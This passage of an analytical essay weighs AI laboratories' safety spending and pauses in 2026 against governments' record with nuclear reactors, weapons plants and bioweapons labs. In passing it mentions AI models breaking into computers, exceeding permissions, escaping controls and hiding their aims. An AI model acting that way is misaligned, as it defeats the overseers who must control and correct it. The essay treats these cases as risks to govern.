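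Anthropic has told investors that frequent releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz also read its prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, the kind of progress that many researchers fear most. He thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Lawyers have good reason to keep promises that might frighten shareholders out of a prospectus, so it may understate what the managers would do for safety. But a company can be sued if its prospectus misleads people, which gives the document more weight than an essay.

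### How much goes to safety

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety work needs a lot of resources, has unclear returns and must compete with other uses of limited money. It did not say there how much it spends on safety, but in September it disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety.

The figure is hard to interpret. It covers a single week, Anthropic measured it, and it depends on what counts as safety. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. The figure also leaves out the computers that serve customers. Some safety work needs skilled people more than chips, so a small share of computing power may understate the effort.

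As a rough estimate, if half of the $70 billion or so that Anthropic owes for computing within a year went to research, a 6 per cent share for safety would be about $2.1 billion. That is a lot for a field that relied on donations a few years ago, but it is less than 1 per cent of the $290 billion a year that Charles Jones's model would justify spending in many of his simulations, though his figure is for the whole country.

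In Gan's model, a catastrophe remained more likely than not even when the share of computing power used for safety increased fivefold. If he is right, we learn more from how long a laboratory is willing to wait than from its safety budget.

### Whether companies pay only after a visible failure

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A harsher reading of 2026 is that the laboratories spent money on safety only after an accident embarrassed them.

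The harsher reading is wrong in its strictest form, because Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in response to test results, as the frameworks call for. Three of the seven decisions did follow a break-in or an escape at the same company. A weaker version of the criticism still holds, because at least five of the seven came after the Hugging Face attack, when politicians and customers were watching closely.

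A pause after an accident may also be a sensible response to new information. Before July, OpenAI's managers may have believed that their barriers would hold. If they cared only about publicity, they had little reason to stop nearly all work on their best models because one model had sent questions to a chatbot. But OpenAI announced that pause on the same day it admitted leaking users' images, when it badly needed to look responsible. Concern for safety and concern for publicity would both have led to the pause, so it is not evidence of which one mattered.

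Announcements are also an incomplete guide to what laboratories did, because a laboratory might never mention that it had cancelled a dangerous experiment or skipped a test. The public record contains mostly failures too big to hide and precautions that companies wanted people to know about.

The sacrifices were also fairly small. OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, though they covered different work. Even so, the company complained about the cost, and it has since cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This supports the idea that companies would accept more delay if their rivals had to accept it too. It also suggests that a company would find it very hard to pause for a year alone.

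Most of the faults that led to these decisions, such as breaking into computers or exceeding permissions, would also have cost shareholders money. It is much harder to find a case where a laboratory gave up a profitable model only because it might one day contribute to human extinction.

Anthropic's delay in November comes closest to a laboratory choosing to give up money for safety. The company says that no incident preceded the delay, and it made the announcement eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them. If the next model would add a fifth to quarterly revenue, waiting six weeks would cost about $1.6 billion, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the company's value.

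Part of the delay also serves shareholders, because the model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets and a thief could sell them to a competitor. The alignment work is more clearly a cost to Anthropic that benefits others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described the company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and said the delay could last longer than six weeks. Outside evaluators may give their opinion in January, but Anthropic alone will decide whether it has met its new standard.

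## How safely governments have run dangerous technologies

If the state owned Anthropic, officials would decide when the next model was safe enough to train. Governments have run nuclear reactors, bomb factories and germ laboratories for decades, so their record gives some idea of how careful those officials would be. The fairest comparisons come from ordinary industries where different kinds of owners do the same work under the same rules.

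### Nuclear reactors under new owners

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the buyers had to sell electricity at market prices. Some politicians feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose fires at the sold plants fell from ten a year to six, while fires at the unsold plants fell from ten to eight. Better technology or stricter rules could explain a fall of two, since they affected both groups. Economists using this method would attribute the other two to the sales.

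Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, lower radiation doses for workers and fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions. In a parallel study, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram reported that the reactors also produced over 40 billion kilowatt-hours more electricity each year.

Hausman thinks both improvements happened because independent owners have a strong reason to prevent faults that would force a shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million of sales every day it is idle. The old utilities had less reason to prevent such faults because their regulated prices covered their costs.

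However, the result is fragile. Unsafe events are rare, so her estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in a *Comment*. An early draft of her original paper (Hausman 2011) had claimed only that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased", which is probably the most defensible conclusion.

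The study is also an imperfect test of state ownership, because most of the unsold reactors belonged to private utilities with regulated prices and only some to government bodies. The comparison mainly shows that a stronger profit motive did not make routine safety worse.

Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe. Fifty sold reactors running for ten years give 500 reactor-years. If the sales had doubled the chance of a serious core accident from one in 20,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, there would still be a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such accident in that time, so the change would probably not show up in the data. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small faults also run a lower risk of disaster. She adds that her explanation depends on a strong regulator able to close an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to shut a plant for good might skip repairs.

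Experience abroad gives little support for a general rule about ownership. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors in 38 countries and found that opening electricity markets to competition coincided with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but small gains or none elsewhere. French reactors, run by a single national monopoly, were once more reliable than American ones, partly because they shared standard designs. But between 2009 and 2018 they were available to run only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for American reactors. Benson also cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. Breakdowns and other forced outages fell by a quarter, so better management did not require private owners. These figures measure reliability, which is related to safety but not the same.

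### Public and private operators under the same environmental laws

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public bodies with companies more directly. Konisky and Teodoro expected public bodies to break environmental rules more often than companies, and regulators to punish public bodies less. A private water company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise charges. Fines also hurt public bodies less because taxpayers pay them, and a regulator can hardly threaten to close a town's only waterworks.

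They tested this on two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11 per cent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 per cent of them government-owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, 89 per cent of them public. They allowed for differences such as size, location, local poverty and past violations. The table shows how much more often public operators broke the rules than similar private ones.

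| Violation | Extra at public operators | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules in a year | 1 percentage point | 9% more |
| Serious breach of clean air rules in a year | 1 percentage point | 20% more |
| Unsafe or badly treated drinking water | 0.02 a year | 14% more |
| Missed water tests or late reports | 0.18 a year | 29% more |

The percentages in the last column make the differences sound larger than they are. A public water utility would commit about one more health violation than a private utility every 50 years, and miss about one more test or report every five or six years. The gap is widest for testing and reporting, which depend mostly on management, whereas dirty source water can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

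Regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke clean air rules than a private one. Public facilities were also punished less on two other measures, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Local governments ran about 95 per cent of the public water utilities, and a small town's waterworks has little in common with a national AI project. But Konisky and Teodoro found the same pattern among federally owned facilities, although there were few of them. More seriously, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant when they included every kind of large air polluter. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation. He said that private ownership can reduce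 accountability, and that public bodies might comply better with more help and stronger incentives.

Konisky and Teodoro recount one case that is more relevant to AI than the averages. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, wanted to finish the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. It lost in court, then won an exemption from Congress. Private companies lobby for exemptions too, but a government project already has allies in office when it starts. James Wilson and Patricia Rachal, whom Konisky and Teodoro cite, concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

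### The Atomic Energy Commission

For two decades the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. In the mid-1960s it asked scientists to update an earlier study of what a severe reactor accident could do. Their draft suggested that the worst accident might kill tens of thousands of people. The commission did not publish the draft, and the public saw it only in 1973.

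By then, tests had raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that its safety rules were too optimistic. The hearings did much to convince Congress that one agency should not do both jobs.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 made one new agency responsible for developing nuclear power and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, responsible for its safety. *Can nuclear power compete* (Rothwell, 1992) describes how a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the commission's staff. In March 1975 a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, owned Browns Ferry, and a private utility owned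 Three Mile Island, so serious accidents happened under both public and private ownership.

Afterwards, the regulator strengthened its permanent inspections at the plants. The operators set up a joint institute to inspect one another, because they had seen that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. This history supports having an independent regulator more clearly than it supports either state or private ownership.

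### Hanford and Sverdlovsk

The government's nuclear weapons plants had much less outside supervision. The Hanford site in Washington State made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and for much of the Cold War arsenal. Its operators stored the liquid waste in underground tanks, and dozens of the tanks later leaked. The site still holds more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste, and the government expects the remaining cleanup to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

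Some of the pollution was deliberate. In December 1949 Hanford released a cloud of radioactive iodine, apparently to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. It contained hundreds of times as much of the iodine as later escaped from Three Mile Island. People living downwind did not find out until 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of old records.

Private contractors ran Hanford throughout, first DuPont and then General Electric. They had little reason to fear lawsuits, because the government protected them from the cost of accidents. States could do little either. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the federal government for past violations of waste and water laws at a uranium plant, though Congress changed the law on hazardous waste later that year. Hanford shows the danger of running a project in secret when regulators have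 little power over its owner, even if companies do the daily work.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Meselson's team then visited the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release.

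The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons seven years before the accident, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting to a secret weapons programme. The programme continued for more than a decade. Such a lie would be harder to maintain in a democracy with a free press, but Hanford's managers in the United States kept their secret for 37 years.

Private companies have caused far more deaths in a single accident. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked poisonous gas and killed several thousand people within days. The plant had been losing money, and its managers had shut off a refrigeration unit that could have slowed the chemical reaction behind the leak. Union Carbide settled for $470 million. The threat of liability and the risk to workers and neighbours had not been enough to make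 the plant safe.

### What states have done well

No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion, although states have built tens of thousands of these weapons. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In two of them, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, ordinary explosives inside the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

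Good engineering accounts for some of this. Designers built bombs so that a fire or a blow at one point should not start a nuclear reaction, and they added code locks. But luck also helped. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. An engineer who reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a disaster.

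Eighty-one years without an accidental explosion are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of one had been a constant 3.7 per cent a year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of none in that time. The true risk was probably lower, but the record alone can't show that it was tiny.

States can also agree to limit a technology, which companies cannot do on their countries' behalf. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. They eliminated nearly 2,700 and let inspectors watch. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, partly because of such treaties.

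In 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This is an encouraging precedent for people who want a state AI project that could stop. But the programme was unusually easy to give up because the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A president who believes that AI will decide the balance of power would be giving up much more by stopping an AI project.

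Treaties to control the arsenals that states have built also fail without inspection or continued political support. The treaty that the Soviet Union broke at Sverdlovsk had no inspectors. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

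The US government's treatment of AI companies in 2026 provides some more recent evidence. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the military was already using Anthropic's Claude in classified systems by the start of the year, and reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused.

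The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms. In March it instead blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as essential to national defence and the second treats it as a danger. The military also kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

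The government relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the first. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for speaking out. The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains, but it may not use that designation to make military contractors cut unrelated ties with Anthropic.
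- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. It accepted that Anthropic could influence how the model behaved, because the company trains it and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm warned that contractors using Claude in government work remained at risk.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

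The Pentagon has not softened its position on Anthropic. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely supply chain risks". He complained that Anthropic would not allow their use to develop weapons or manage battles, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed that figure.

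The Pentagon has a reasonable case. An elected government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight, and a general has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order. But the government could have dealt with that worry by choosing another supplier. According to Judge Lin, it went further and tried to make an example of a company that insisted on limits. Researchers at a state laboratory who wanted similar limits would probably have no right to sue their employer over how it used the model.

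The dispute is about how the military may use a model. A government could be reckless about that and still be careful about losing control of AI. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 counts in the government's favour, although the department's stated reason was national security.

### Speed and talks with China

The president has been less cautious about the pace of AI development than the heads of the laboratories, and in September he rejected their calls to slow down. Neither the voluntary accord he signed later that month nor the steps the White House announced in December limit how fast the laboratories may go. If the same administration had owned the laboratories in September, it could have slowed them all at once, but by its own account it did not want to.

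In late September the United States and China also agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks about advanced AI, as Axios and Reuters reported. The next exchange was due by November. No laboratory could have arranged this, and it might eventually allow both countries to slow down together. But talks can take a long time to produce limits. Washington and Moscow set up their emergency hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, or to let inspectors visit missile sites until 1987.

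One president's conduct is limited evidence about state control, since another president might worry more about extinction. But a state project would probably outlast several presidents, and the least careful of them would have the same laboratory and powers as the others.

### What carries over to AI

The cases of government secrecy apply most directly to AI. Radiation and disease leave traces that outsiders can detect. In 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted that one of its reactors had exploded. An AI system that escaped its controls inside a secret data centre might leave no trace that outsiders could find. Companies also hide failures, but their employees can talk to reporters with less fear of prison, and courts can order the companies to hand over records.

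The study of reactor sales applies less well to AI. It describes private owners overseen by a regulator that could close their plants, and no American regulator has the power to stop a training run. In a reactor, bad maintenance can cause both small faults and disasters, so correcting the cause of small faults also helps prevent disasters. An AI system that hid its aims might show very few small faults, which would leave little to correct before a disaster.

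Konisky and Teodoro argue that public bodies break more rules because they can be short of money and because they have powerful allies. Only the second reason fits a state AI project, which would probably have plenty of money, unlike a small town's waterworks. Congress exempted a dam from the law to save the money already spent on it, and it might do the same for a project that the president considered vital to national survival.

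The safety of nuclear bombs is a poor guide to how safely governments would run advanced AI. A bomb sits in storage almost all the time, and engineers can burn or drop copies without nuclear material to see which parts fail. An AI system has to run to be useful, and nobody knows how to build the equivalent of a bomb's safety switches into a system more capable than its operators.

In each of these cases, people also survived to learn from the failure. The accident in North Carolina led to safer bombs, and Three Mile Island led to better training for reactor operators. None of these cases involved a plant or laboratory that might have killed everyone by mistake.

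The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, and others kept checking the result before and after the first test in July 1945. So a wartime government project with no investors did consider whether its own product might end the world. Its scientists could use physics to reach a fairly definite answer, which nobody can yet do for advanced AI. A few scientists and officials decided in secret, on everyone's behalf, that the remaining doubt was small enough.
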